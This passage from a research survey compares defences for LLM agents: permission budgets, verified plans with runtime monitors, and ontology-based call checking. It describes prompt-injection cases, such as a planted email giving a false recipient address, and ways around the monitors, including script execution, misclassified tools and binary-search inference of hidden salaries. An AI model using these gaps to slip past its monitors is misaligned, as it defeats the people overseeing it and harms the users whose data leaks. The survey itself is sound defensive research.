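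In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) try to remove the labels of inputs that a model didn't use. Their tool measures the model's attention to each input while the model writes its answer, and is trained on labelled examples to recognise which attention patterns indicate real use. In a test on an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels and let no attacks through. Xu and colleagues can set the tool to miss about 1% of the inputs that did matter. That rate is an average over calls similar to those used for calibration, so it may not hold if an attacker chooses an unusual call.

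### ChainCaps: permissions that can only shrink

ChainCaps is a proxy, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. It checks each call as it happens and has no fixed plan, so the agent can choose every action after seeing the result of the last one. The agent and the tools need no changes, and the check typically adds 0.13 milliseconds to a call.

Every value carries a budget, which is a list of the places it may still go. An entry can be quite specific, such as a single folder or web addresses that begin a certain way. When a tool combines several values, the result may go only where all of them could go:

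```
salary data:        screen
industry figures:   screen, email
summary of both:    screen
```

The tool's own settings can shorten the list further. In symbols, if the tool t makes y from x₁ and x₂, then

```
B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ B(x₂)
```

where B is a value's budget, Pass(t) is the longest budget that the tool's output may have, and ∩ keeps only what appears on every list. This operation never adds an entry, so no sequence of tools can restore a permission that one of the original sources lacked. Jiang and colleagues prove this as a theorem. The only exception is a signed permission that works once, for one particular request.

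The proxy can't detect which parts of a conversation influenced what the model wrote next, so it treats everything the model writes as possibly affected by anything it has already read. This causes label creep again, so once the agent has opened the salary spreadsheet, it can't email anything it writes until the proxy resets. On a set of harder legitimate tasks, ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45%, or 20% if it reset at the start of each task.

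Jiang and colleagues argue that budgets are more practical than single labels. Ten possible destinations give 1,024 combinations of permissions, and a system with one label per value would need a label for each combination. A budget needs only ten yes-or-no entries. When they replayed recorded runs, they found that budgets blocked about three times as many attacks as single labels. But they compared ChainCaps with a simplified version of Costa and colleagues' system. The original also allows labels that list authorised readers, and it combines those lists the same way ChainCaps combines budgets.

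Budgets don't solve the problem of the Acme invoice either. Someone has to decide whether data from invoices may reach the payment tool. Allowing it lets the attacker's account number through, but blocking it stops the agent from paying genuine invoices. A budget also doesn't establish whether a payment follows the company's own rules, so that needs a separate check.

### How well ChainCaps worked

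Jiang and colleagues wrote 56 attacks and 26 legitimate tasks and ran each three times on five models, with and without ChainCaps. Without it, every model completed all the legitimate tasks.

| Model | Attack success without ChainCaps | Attack success with ChainCaps | Legitimate tasks completed with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
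| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

ChainCaps appears to reduce utility far less than SPA does, but the two tests used different kinds of task. Jiang and colleagues chose legitimate tasks that an agent could complete without breaking the policy, such as sending a message to an approved recipient. AgentDojo's tasks weren't written to fit any such policy, and many of them require the agent to act on outside data. ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45% of the harder tasks, and that figure better indicates what might happen in an office where nobody has arranged the work to suit the rules.

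ChainCaps's protection depends heavily on the manifests, the files that list where each source's data may go and what each tool can do. In a separate test with manifests written by experts, it blocked every attack and let the agent finish every legitimate task. With manifests written from a checklist, it blocked 90.9% of the attacks and still let the agent finish every task. With naive manifests, it blocked only 27.3% of the attacks and let the agent finish only half of the tasks. These percentages are consistent with a test of as few as 11 attacks, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between expert and naive manifests is very large.

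SPA's labels depend on similar decisions, and both labels and contracts can go out of date without anyone editing them. Suppose a company marks its staff directory as trusted and later allows outside contractors to edit their own entries. The directory tool keeps the same name, contract and label, but the agent can now read text written by a contractor, and the harness will treat that text as trusted.

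ChainCaps can also control only the data movements that its proxy detects. Most of the successful attacks used shell commands, scripts or planted instructions. For example, an agent might write private data into a script and run it later. The proxy would detect the file being saved and the program being started, but not the message that the program sent. A general-purpose `execute` primitive creates the same weakness in any action vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues say that closing the gap requires monitoring by the operating system or the network.

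Another approach is to check the script itself. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let an agent write programs in a restricted form of the programming language Scala. Secret documents arrive in a wrapper that the agent's code can't open. The agent can pass in a function that works on the contents, for example to count words or compare two contracts, and the result comes back in the same kind of wrapper. If the function tries to write a file or use the network, the compiler rejects the program before it runs.

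This lets the agent use loops, functions and variables without a fixed list of permitted steps. Unlike SPA, it also lets the agent correct a rejected program and try again. Odersky and colleagues found no significant loss in task performance. Their approach works only if the agent has no other way to run code, and someone still has to decide which documents go into the wrapper.

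## An airline agent whose plans are proved to follow policy

SPA and ChainCaps control where data may go. A company also has rules about what its staff must do and in what order, and most of these have nothing to do with secrecy or trust. An airline, for example, may forbid staff to cancel a booking once the customer has flown part of it. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a plan for each request and has a program verifier try to prove that the plan follows such rules before the plan runs. The system is a good test of the specification claim because a verifier can't prove that a plan follows a rule until someone has given the rule one exact meaning.

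### Rules for one call and rules for a sequence

Soteria uses contracts for single tools and policies for whole sequences of tool calls. For example, a policy might require the agent to check something before it makes a payment.

The airline is fictional and comes from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service conversations. Each agent receives a written policy and a set of tools. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that the airline's policy contains two warnings that the booking system does not check the cancellation rules. The cancellation tool will cancel any booking, so the agent has to apply the rules itself.

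He and colleagues translate the rule about flown flights into this formula, slightly simplified:

```
∀c : Cancel-Resv.  ∃d : No-Flown.
     d ≺ c   and   d.rid = c.rid   and   d.result = true
```

In words, every call c that cancels a reservation must come after a call d to `No-Flown` that returned true for the same reservation. The symbol ≺ means "happened before", and `rid` is the reservation's ID.

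The written rule does not define what counts as checking, so an agent might look at the dates in the booking or ask the customer. Under the formula, only a call to `No-Flown` counts, and anyone can look for that call in the log.

This precision depends on having a primitive for the check. He and colleagues' airline tools include three that check for flown flights, check for flights the airline has cancelled, and calculate a booking's age. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists the τ²-bench airline tools without these three, so He and colleagues probably added them. Without them, the agent would do the same checks in its own reasoning, which a formula about tool calls can't cover.

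A policy can also restrict where a value comes from. One example policy requires a refund amount to derive from an earlier lookup of the same reservation, which stops an agent from making up a figure. That policy would still accept a refund of twice the fare, since that amount also derives from the lookup.

### A plan with a missing step

In Soteria's plan language, a plan is a set of states joined by transitions. A state is a stage in the procedure, such as looking up the booking. A transition moves the plan to another state and can make one tool call. If a state has several transitions, each has a guard, a condition that determines whether the plan may take it.

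Suppose a customer asks to cancel reservation RES123. To keep the example small, He and colleagues use two rules: no flight may already have been flown, and the customer must have booked within the last 24 hours. They give this faulty plan, shown here in a condensed layout:

```
LOOKUP        resv = call(Get-Resv, rid)             -> CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE     hrs = call(Hours-Diff, resv.ts, time)  -> CHECK_RULES
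CHECK_RULES   if hrs <= 24                           -> DO_CANCEL
              else                                   -> NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL     call(Cancel-Resv, rid, reason)         -> DONE
```

The plan ends either at DONE, with the reservation cancelled, or at NOT_PERMITTED, with nothing changed. It handles the 24-hour rule correctly but never checks whether the customer has already flown.

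Soteria passes the plan to Dafny, a program verifier that tries to prove logical statements automatically. The check works like this:

1. Dafny tracks what must be true at each state. At DO_CANCEL, for instance, the plan has looked up the reservation and established that the booking is at most 24 hours old.
2. At each tool call, those facts must guarantee the tool's precondition.
3. The plan must never get stuck. CHECK_RULES passes because any number of hours is either at most 24 or more than 24.
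4. Dafny keeps an imaginary log of the calls that each path would make. At each end state, it tries to prove that every cancellation in the log has an earlier, matching call to `No-Flown` that returned true.

At NOT_PERMITTED the log contains no cancellation, so the rule holds. At DONE the log contains one cancellation but no calls to `No-Flown`, so the proof fails, and Soteria reports to the planner which rule the plan breaks.

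The planner can fix this by adding a state that calls `No-Flown` before the cancellation. The plan must also branch on the result, because if it cancelled regardless, Dafny could not prove that the result was true and would reject the plan again.

The planner had up to eight retries in the main experiments. It also had a library of verified sub-plans for standard jobs, such as cancelling or refunding, which it could call like tools. In a test on the airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed every check with the library, compared with 38 of 60 without it. If a plan still fails after the last retry, Soteria uses the version that came closest to passing and warns the agent about the rules it could not prove the plan follows.

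The language has no open-ended loops, and a plan can't return to an earlier state. For decisions that need judgement, such as choosing a flight, a plan can call a model and set a condition that the answer must meet. In He and colleagues' example, each chosen flight must have enough seats. That condition is easy to check, but meeting it doesn't mean the customer would like the flight.

### Checking the agent as it acts

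The model can depart from a plan that has been proved to follow policy, so Soteria checks every call again at run time. Suppose the agent looks up RES123 and immediately tries to cancel it. A monitor adds the proposed cancellation to the real log, evaluates the formulas, and finds no call to `No-Flown`. It blocks the cancellation and reports the missing call to the agent. If the agent then calls `No-Flown` and it returns true, the agent can retry the cancellation and it will go through.

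The plan helps the agent recover from a block. The harness shows the plan to the agent as a flowchart of the remaining steps and removes branches as results arrive. If the booking turns out to be 26 hours old, the branch that leads to cancellation disappears. The agent doesn't have to follow the flowchart. If the customer also asks about another booking, the agent can look it up, because lookups don't break any rules. A strict mode for high-stakes work blocks every call that isn't in the plan.

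Blocking calls can't enforce a rule about what must happen later. The second set of tests by He and colleagues comes from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files and other software. One of their rules for it requires the agent to read back every file it writes. An agent that writes a file and then stops breaks this rule without making any call the monitor could block. Dafny can prove in advance that the plan includes the reading, and the monitor checks for unmet obligations when the task ends.

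The monitor also stops the agent if a tool's result contradicts its postcondition, since the proof assumed that the contract was accurate. This would catch some definition drift. For example, the agent would halt if the cancellation tool began to leave reservations marked "pending". But the monitor would not detect that `No-Flown` had begun to ignore flights on partner airlines if that tool's contract specified only that it returns true or false.

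### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline tasks and 114 online-shop tasks from τ²-bench, and 43 tasks from Toolathlon. They compared it with an agent that had the policy only in its prompt, and with three other safeguards. In NeMo Guardrails, a second model judges each call. AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts check calls against rules as the agent works.

Soteria had no violations with any of the four models, a conformance rate of 100%, while no alternative exceeded 93% on any benchmark. He and colleagues count a task as a success only if the agent completes it without a violation, and Soteria's success rate was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than the best alternative's. The table gives these success rates and the highest share of tasks that any alternative completed, with or without violations.

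| Tasks | Model | Best alternative, violations ignored | Best alternative, no violations | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Airline | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.0% | 36.0% | 62.0% |
| Airline | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Airline | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Shop | GPT-5.4-mini | 28.1% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Shop | Gemini 3 Flash | 42.1% | 38.6% | 45.6% |
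| Shop | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.6% | 31.6% | 56.1% |
| Shop | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Toolathlon | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.3% | 2.3% | 16.3% |
| Toolathlon | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Toolathlon | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

On the airline and shop tasks, Soteria did at least as well as every alternative, even ignoring violations. On Toolathlon, the rules caused it to complete fewer tasks than an unprotected agent with both Claude models.

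The perfect conformance score follows largely from the design, because the monitor blocks calls that would break a formula and He and colleagues used the same formulas to count violations. Their count may also overstate how often the alternatives broke policy. An agent that read the flight dates in a booking, correctly concluded that no flight had departed and then cancelled would still have broken the formula, because it never called `No-Flown`. They don't report how often this happened.

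The main results come from one attempt at each task. When He and colleagues repeated the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria's success rate averaged 50.8%, compared with 48.0% for AgentSpec and 35.2% for the unprotected agent. The confidence intervals for Soteria and AgentSpec overlap, so for this model Soteria's advantage over AgentSpec, an ordinary rule checker, could be due to chance.

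The largest gain was on the shop tasks, where Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards often gathered everything it needed and then handed the customer to a human instead of making the change. It made the expected change in 57% of the tasks that needed one. With a plan that specified which change to make and when, it made the change every time.

Soteria writes a new plan at each turn of a conversation, which is expensive. An airline task with Opus 4.6 cost about $0.80 with Soteria, compared with $0.32 for the unprotected agent. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and Soteria cost less than half as much as the unprotected agent on those tasks.

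### Why SPA lost tasks and Soteria gained them

SPA's label checks roughly halved the number of tasks its agent completed, and Girrens and Wang think strict rules about trust inevitably cause some loss of this kind. He et al. conclude that safety need not reduce usefulness. Both views can be right because the two systems enforce very different rules.

An agent can often satisfy an airline rule by taking one more step, such as checking the flights after a blocked cancellation and then trying again. But SPA has to refuse to pay an emailed bill even when the user wants it paid, because no extra lookup will make the account number on the bill trusted. The airline's policy was also written for the agent's job, whereas SPA's labels forbid actions that many of its test tasks require.

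The two experiments also used different baselines. Girrens and Wang added label checks to an agent that already had a fixed plan, while He and colleagues mainly compared Soteria with agents that had no plan. Their airline experiment, which added Soteria's parts one at a time, gives a fairer comparison. With GPT-5.4-mini, the success rate rose from 34% for the unprotected agent to 44% with a plan alone, 46% with verification added, 50% with sub-plans and 60% with the monitor. Adding the monitor also raised the share of tasks completed, whether or not the agent violated policy, from 54% to 60% with GPT-5.4-mini and left it at 62% with Gemini 3 Flash.

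Soteria can be more forgiving than SPA because it guards against an agent's mistakes. SPA is designed for cases where an attacker wrote some of the data, so it allows one planning attempt and gives the planner no feedback. He and colleagues didn't test Soteria against attackers. Soteria's agent reads tool results as it works, so text planted in one could steer it towards any harmful action that the formulas allow.

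*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that recovery matters. A model turns a security rule into a Python function that checks each of the agent's actions. On an existing benchmark of attacks, the agent completed 38.1% of its tasks when the harness blocked offending actions without explanation, and 63.3% when the harness blocked only the offending tool call and told the agent which rule it had broken. Almost no attacks succeeded in either case, though the attacks weren't designed to exploit the feedback. When the harness explained the violation but blocked nothing, 11.9% of the attacks succeeded.

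Blocking can make an agent fail at legitimate tasks even when every customer is honest. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested ToolGuard, which checks a call's arguments with generated code, on the same airline tasks. Without ToolGuard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all four attempts at 72% of the tasks. With it, the share fell to 58%, because the guard blocked too many legitimate changes. Dantas and colleagues call this kind of loss the verifier tax. Soteria's results suggest that a company can avoid much of it if the agent has a permitted way forward and can see what it is.

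### From written policy to formulas

Dafny can prove that a plan obeys the formulas, but people have to check that the formulas match the policy. In Soteria, a language model drafts the formulas from the policy and the tool descriptions. He and colleagues then went through each policy clause by clause, correcting the drafts and writing missing formulas by hand. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 98 formulas, 24 of them for the airline. The review missed some errors, and they corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results.

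Some of the airline formulas still look looser than the rules they represent. One rule sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the formula accepts either amount regardless of what happened to the flight. A family of four could receive $400 for a delay instead of $200, and the agent would still have a perfect conformance score. He and colleagues' fuller cancellation plan lets insured customers cancel for health or weather reasons, but the formula requires only that they have insurance. The printed formulas are abbreviated, so the code may be stricter.

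A third gap involves a workaround in one airline task, where an unprotected agent upgraded a booking to business class, which customers may cancel at any time, and then cancelled it. He and colleagues say the policy doesn't permit this, but none of the 24 formulas seems to forbid it, as long as the agent checks for flown flights and looks up the booking again after the upgrade. The benchmark gave the run full credit, so its designers may have read the policy differently. If so, the disagreement is about what the airline's rule means, which no verifier can settle.

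*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) separates two questions a reviewer should ask: whether every requirement has a rule, and whether every rule matches its requirement. To answer the second, a model describes each formal rule in English without seeing the original policy, and the system compares the description with that policy. For the compensation formula, the description would probably be "$100 or $50 per passenger", and a reader could notice that the reasons for compensation were missing.

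### How well models translate

Dantas and colleagues take their low scores for translation into PDDL from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). Zuo and colleagues gave models English descriptions of simple planning problems, such as rearranging blocks, and compared each translation with a correct one. GPT-4o produced a solvable problem 94.4% of the time but the right problem only 24.8% of the time, so a planner would have accepted most of its wrong translations. The best model, which they had trained for the task, was right 34.2% of the time. But many of the errors were declarations of object types that the test didn't use, so the models misread the English less often than the figures suggest.

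Later results depend heavily on the task. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested GPT-4.1-mini on a sample of Planetarium problems, with up to two rounds of repair. It got 26.7% right, or 41.7% when the prompt included a worked example. On comparable problems from another benchmark, it got 84.2% right without an example and 71.4% with one. Rosa and colleagues also used the model to critique the translations. They checked 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 13, so a second model's approval may be weak evidence that a translation is correct.

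Translation is easier when the vocabulary is already fixed and the model only has to state a goal in it. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) asked six models from 2025 to translate 90 goals for video game tests. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the available vocabulary. The models handled 92% to 96% of the goals correctly. Together, they wrote a formula for an inexpressible goal 18 times and wrongly rejected an expressible one 9 times. If a model wrote a formula for a company policy that the vocabulary could not express, the formula would look official but mean something different from the policy.

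Translating the airline policy is closer to Balyo and colleagues' task than to Planetarium. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, a model's rules for that policy passed 32 of 33 handwritten tests. Newer models will probably make fewer errors on clear sentences, but omissions are harder to notice. The compiler in *NOMOS* (2026) drew rules from only six of the policy's eight sections, and the experiment could not count violations of a clause that had no rule. Rules can also be too strict. Two of the 45 rules in *LEANGUARD* (2026) forbid things that the written policies allow, even after people had corrected them by hand. Writing every rule by hand can leave gaps too. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a medical policy with 88 rules, of which people had hand-coded 23, while an automatic system covered more.

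In VeriGuard, a model writes both the checking function and the conditions that the function must meet. A verifier called Nagini then tries to prove that the function meets them. If the model misreads the rule the same way both times, the proof succeeds even though the function enforces the wrong rule. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on a person confirming the conditions. In their step-by-step test, attack success had already fallen to zero before they added the proof.

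### Rules that leave no trace in the tool calls

The policy review by He and colleagues covers rules about database changes that can be enforced from the record of tool calls. Much of the airline's policy concerns the conversation. Before charging a card, the agent has to summarise the booking, offer insurance and get the customer's explicit agreement. An agent could charge a customer who had said "let me think about it" and still satisfy all 24 formulas. Kang and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the airline's requirements are procedural, which includes both these conversational rules and checks that do appear in the log, such as looking up a booking first.

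In Kang and colleagues' own system, a model reads the whole conversation and checks each change before the agent makes it. This raised the share of airline tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all four attempts from 72% to 78%. In a simpler version of the system with GPT 5.4, the agent succeeded in 26% of attempts at tasks that needed a change. When the checking model couldn't see what the customer and the agent had said, the agent succeeded in none of 104 attempts. But the check relies on a model's judgement, which nobody can prove correct in advance.

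The airline could add a primitive that lets a formula check for consent, as He and colleagues did for flown flights. A `confirm` tool could show the customer the flights and the price and return true only if she pressed a button. A policy could then require that call before every charge. The log would record that she pressed the button, but she could still have missed a mistake, such as a return flight on the wrong day.

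## An ontology of actions for tool-using agents

Soteria's formulas refer to tools by name, so a rule about one tool doesn't restrict another tool that performs the same action. If the airline bought a competitor whose booking system had a tool called `void_booking`, an agent could use it to cancel a half-flown trip without breaking the formula about `Cancel-Resv`. This is the reverse of the problem with the two suppliers' `hold_order` tools, which shared a name but had different meanings.

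A company could define sending email as a class of actions, write its rules for that class, and record which tools belong to it, instead of copying every rule for every tool. If it has 20 rules about sending email and five tools that send it, copying produces 100 rules, and a sixth tool adds another 20. With the class, the company needs 25 statements (20 rules and five records of which tools belong), and a sixth tool adds one. A rule about sending any kind of message would also cover email, just as a search for viral pneumonia finds influenza pneumonia.

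Xiong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureGARD*, use an ontology of this kind to check an agent's tool calls.

### How SecureGARD checks a call

SecureGARD is a guard between the agent's planner and its tools. It first translates each tool call into a record of the action's class, its effects, the role of each argument and the context, which includes where each argument's value came from and whether the call belongs to the agent's plan.

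The roles matter as much as the class. Suppose one of the online shop's payment suppliers offers `refund(order, amount)` in dollars and another offers `reverse_charge(txn, cents)`. To enforce a $100 limit across both tools, somebody has to put them in a class called Refund and also record that the second tool takes its amount in cents, so 9000 means $90.

The ontology links classes of action to states through four relations.

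| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| requires | The state must hold before the action | Sending an email requires a verified recipient |
| establishes | The action makes the state true | Creating a folder establishes that the folder exists |
| invalidates | The action makes the state false or unusable | Deleting a file invalidates that the file exists |
| observes | The action can reveal whether the state holds | Looking up a contact observes whether a recipient is verified |

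The first three correspond to the preconditions, additions and deletions in Nilsson and Fikes's robot operators. The fourth has no counterpart there, because those operators describe how an action changes the world but not what it reveals.

SecureGARD gives each call one of three verdicts. A call is forbidden if it goes beyond what the user's request authorises, for example by changing something that has nothing to do with the user's goal. Otherwise, SecureGARD works out which required states it has not yet verified:

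```
missing = states the action requires − states verified so far
```

A call is waiting if anything is missing; otherwise, it is ready and can run. After a successful call, SecureGARD removes the states that the action invalidates and adds those it establishes. It adds an observed state only if the tool's structured result confirms that state. Neither the planner's own claims nor free text in an email can add a state.

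When a call is waiting, the planner is notified of what is missing and can propose another action to supply it. That action must pass the same checks.

### Sending a payroll file to Dora

Xiong and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to send `payroll.pdf` to Dora. An attacker has planted an email that gives a false address for her and claims that the address is already verified.

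1. The agent believes the email and proposes sending the file to the false address.
2. SecureGARD classifies the call as sending an email, with the false address as the recipient.
3. Sending an email requires a verified recipient, in this case confirmation that the address belongs to Dora. The attacker's claim doesn't count, so the call is waiting.
4. The ontology lists a contact lookup as a way to observe that state. The planner proposes one, and SecureGARD allows it.
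5. The lookup returns a different address for Dora. SecureGARD checks the original call again and forbids it.

If the addresses had matched, the agent could have sent the file. SPA would have refused in both cases if its email tool required trusted data. But SecureGARD's decision is only as reliable as the contact list. If the user had once asked the agent to save contact details from incoming emails, the attacker's address might already be in it.

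### Results on three benchmarks

Xiong and colleagues tested SecureGARD on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection part of Agent Security Bench (ASB), and AgentDyn, a benchmark with changing environments and unfamiliar tools. They used GPT-4o-mini (a small model from 2024) and the newer Qwen3.8-Flash. Each table cell gives the percentage without any defence, then with SecureGARD.

| Benchmark | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success |
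|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 67.4 → 58.8 | 37.3 → 61.6 | 27.3 → 0 |
| AgentDojo | Qwen3.8-Flash | 87.3 → 61.4 | 69.9 → 69.8 | 2.8 → 0 |
| ASB | GPT-4o-mini | 51.7 → 34.8 | 37.7 → 32.5 | 49.1 → 0 |
| ASB | Qwen3.8-Flash | 23.7 → 35.3 | 14.8 → 22.3 | 10.5 → 0 |
| AgentDyn | GPT-4o-mini | 46.7 → 20.0 | 35.7 → 22.5 | 50.0 → 0 |
| AgentDyn | Qwen3.8-Flash | 73.3 → 26.7 | 69.6 → 21.2 | 2.2 → 0 |

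No attack succeeded in any of these tests, nor in three further rounds on AgentDojo with different random seeds. The four AgentDojo rounds include 1,908 attacked runs but repeat the same 477 attacks. Zero successes in 477 independent trials would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.6%. This estimate applies only to attacks like the benchmark's, and an attacker who knew how SecureGARD worked could try a different kind of attack.

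An agent can also score zero by doing very little. CaMeL let no attacks through on AgentDyn either, but it completed none of the tasks. SecureGARD did much better. It completed more tasks than DRIFT, the rival defence that came closest overall, in all six settings under attack and in five of the six without an attack.

SecureGARD compares less favorably with an undefended agent. On AgentDyn, it kept Qwen3.8-Flash from completing nearly two thirds of the tasks it could otherwise complete, to stop attacks that succeeded 2.2% of the time without it. The case for SecureGARD is strongest with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, where the undefended agent often followed planted instructions and failed at its real task. If newer models keep getting better at ignoring such instructions, a guard like this will prevent fewer attacks for the same loss of useful work. That tradeoff could still be worthwhile for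 an agent that can empty a bank account, but probably not for one that books meeting rooms.

### Rules learned on one benchmark and used on two others

SecureGARD's ontology began with a small set of rules and gained 24 more from training runs on AgentDojo. Xiong and colleagues then used it unchanged on ASB and AgentDyn. Those two benchmarks are the fairer tests, because the attack-free AgentDojo scores cover all 97 tasks, including those used in the training runs.

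The zero attack success rates on ASB and AgentDyn could be due to the learned rules, the rest of SecureGARD, or both. To separate their effects, Xiong and colleagues also ran GPT-4o-mini on ASB with the original ontology. Attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time, compared with 49.1% for the undefended agent and zero with the 24 new rules. Utility hardly changed. So the learned rules helped on unfamiliar tasks, but SecureGARD provided most of the protection without them. There is no such comparison for AgentDyn.

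### What stopped the attacks

SecureGARD also cleans tool results before the planner reads them, leaving unaffected fields intact. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, it altered at least one result in 421 of the 477 attacked runs. The agent proposed an action that matched the attacker's goal in only 38 runs, and SecureGARD rejected or deferred such an action in 13 of those.

In 26 runs, an action that matched the attacker's goal went ahead. None of these runs counted as a successful attack, because the benchmark requires the attacker to achieve the whole objective. For instance, emailing the attacker without attaching the right file might not count. The verdicts did not catch everything, and I would not want to rely on such actions falling short of the full objective.

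Xiong and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the ontology's reasoning about states, the attack success rate on AgentDojo rose to 0.21% (one attack in 477). Without the rule that ties every change to the user's goal, it rose to 1.7% (eight attacks). The check that protects the payroll file in the example therefore made little difference to security on this benchmark, though it may matter more against attacks that get past the cleaning.

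Removing the shared classes lowered the share of tasks completed the most, by 34.1 percentage points without an attack and 29.3 points under attack. Removing the agent's chance to recover from a waiting verdict lowered it by 8.3 and 9.8 points, respectively, and let no attacks through. As with Soteria and VeriGuard, an agent gets more done if it can find out what is missing and supply it.

### A call in the wrong class

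All of these checks depend on SecureGARD classifying the call correctly, and Xiong and colleagues don't report how often it misclassifies calls.

The harm from misclassifying an action depends on which category it is put in. Suppose a document tool has an action called `share`, which emails somebody a link to a file. If SecureGARD classifies `share` as a change of settings, it won't require a verified recipient, and the payroll file can go to the attacker. If it classifies a contact lookup as sending an email, it will hold up a harmless call, and somebody will probably notice. A mistake about what an action observes could be worse than either. If a web search counted as a contact lookup, an attacker could verify his own address by putting it on a web page.

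Shared classes also make each mistake bigger. When a company writes its rules tool by tool, leaving one out creates one gap. If it instead writes twenty rules for a class of email tools, one wrong entry in the class list can exempt a tool from all twenty until someone corrects it. The list of which tools belong to which classes therefore deserves at least as much review as the rules.

Some tools don't belong to any one class. A tool called `update_order` might correct an address or cancel the order, depending on its arguments, and a general-purpose `execute` could do almost anything. The guard has to classify each call to such a tool by its arguments.

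Pathirage, Seneviratne and McGuinness, in *ARGOS*, do this for agents that write their own queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. Nobody can list all the queries in advance, so ARGOS breaks each one into its grammatical parts and labels every column according to how the query uses it. This is their example:

```
SELECT name, SUM(salary) FROM employees WHERE dept_id > 10
```

The query displays names and total salaries, which ARGOS calls viewing. It uses the department number only to choose rows, which ARGOS calls processing. A company can permit one use of a column and prohibit the other. ARGOS can assign these labels from the grammar of the query, without using a language model to infer what the agent is doing.

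Even when every action is labeled correctly, the labels can be too coarse to protect what a rule is meant to hide. Suppose an agent may view names and process salaries but not view salaries. It could ask whether Ann is among the employees who earn more than $500,000, then, if not, more than $250,000, and so on, halving the range each time. Twenty such queries would find any whole-dollar salary up to about a million dollars (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). ARGOS would label every query correctly, and none would break the rule. The company could prohibit processing salaries as well, but then the agent couldn't answer a harmless question about how many people earn less than a certain amount.

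### Building the tools from the ontology

In *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents*, Zhou, Butler and colleagues (2026) generate new tools from the ontology, so they don't have to classify existing ones. Each tool has a class, typed arguments and checks from the start. The agent can change its data only by calling these tools.

Their agent read 30 chemistry papers about making cage-like molecules and recorded the procedures in a database. It used tools such as `create_temperature`, which checks the number and its unit against the ontology before recording anything. The ontology's formal definitions become checks like this one, which the agent can't bypass. The ontology's plain-English comments, such as advice on when to reuse an existing entry, become guidance in the tools' descriptions, which the agent may ignore.

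Of the items the agent recorded, 84.4% matched what people had found in the same papers, and it found 80.8% of what they had found. All 393 chemicals it recorded were right, but it missed another 282. When Zhou and colleagues disabled the checks and the error messages together, the agent recorded fewer complete steps and made more mistakes in numbering them, but it is unclear how much each had helped.

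Roughly one in six recorded items was wrong, even though the tools had accepted it. The experiment had no attackers, so it is evidence only for the specification claim.

A language model writes the tools' code, so someone still has to check that `create_temperature` does what the ontology requires. The approach also requires control over the tools, so the online shop could generate its own refund tool this way but not its payment supplier's software.

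### Revising the rules offline

Someone has to update an ontology of actions when new tools arrive or a rule turns out to be wrong. The Gene Ontology has human editors for this. In SecureGARD, a language model proposes the changes, but only before the agent is deployed.

Xiong and colleagues used 40% of AgentDojo's tasks to propose rules and 10% to test them, and held out the other half. They first discarded failures unrelated to the ontology, such as tool crashes. GPT-4o then suggested rules, using only the four relations and a fixed list of actions and states. To suggest "sending an email requires a verified recipient", for example, it needed evidence from several separate tasks that the email could not be sent without a verified recipient and could be sent with one.

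A program accepted a rule only if the rule corrected the mistake that had prompted it, introduced no contradiction, preserved a protected set of earlier conclusions and caused no conflicts in the test tasks. Results from those tasks could be used only to reject a rule. Xiong and colleagues then froze the ontology, because an attacker might be able to teach the agent a bad rule if it could revise its rules while it worked.

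SecureGARD uses `requires` both for conditions imposed by the software and for safety policies, so a reviewer can't tell from the relation alone which kind a rule describes. Training runs can reveal a software condition, such as that a file must exist before an agent can send it. They can't reveal in the same way that a recipient must be verified, because an email program will deliver a message to any working address. Someone has to decide that sending to an unverified recipient is unsafe before a training run that does so can count as a failure.

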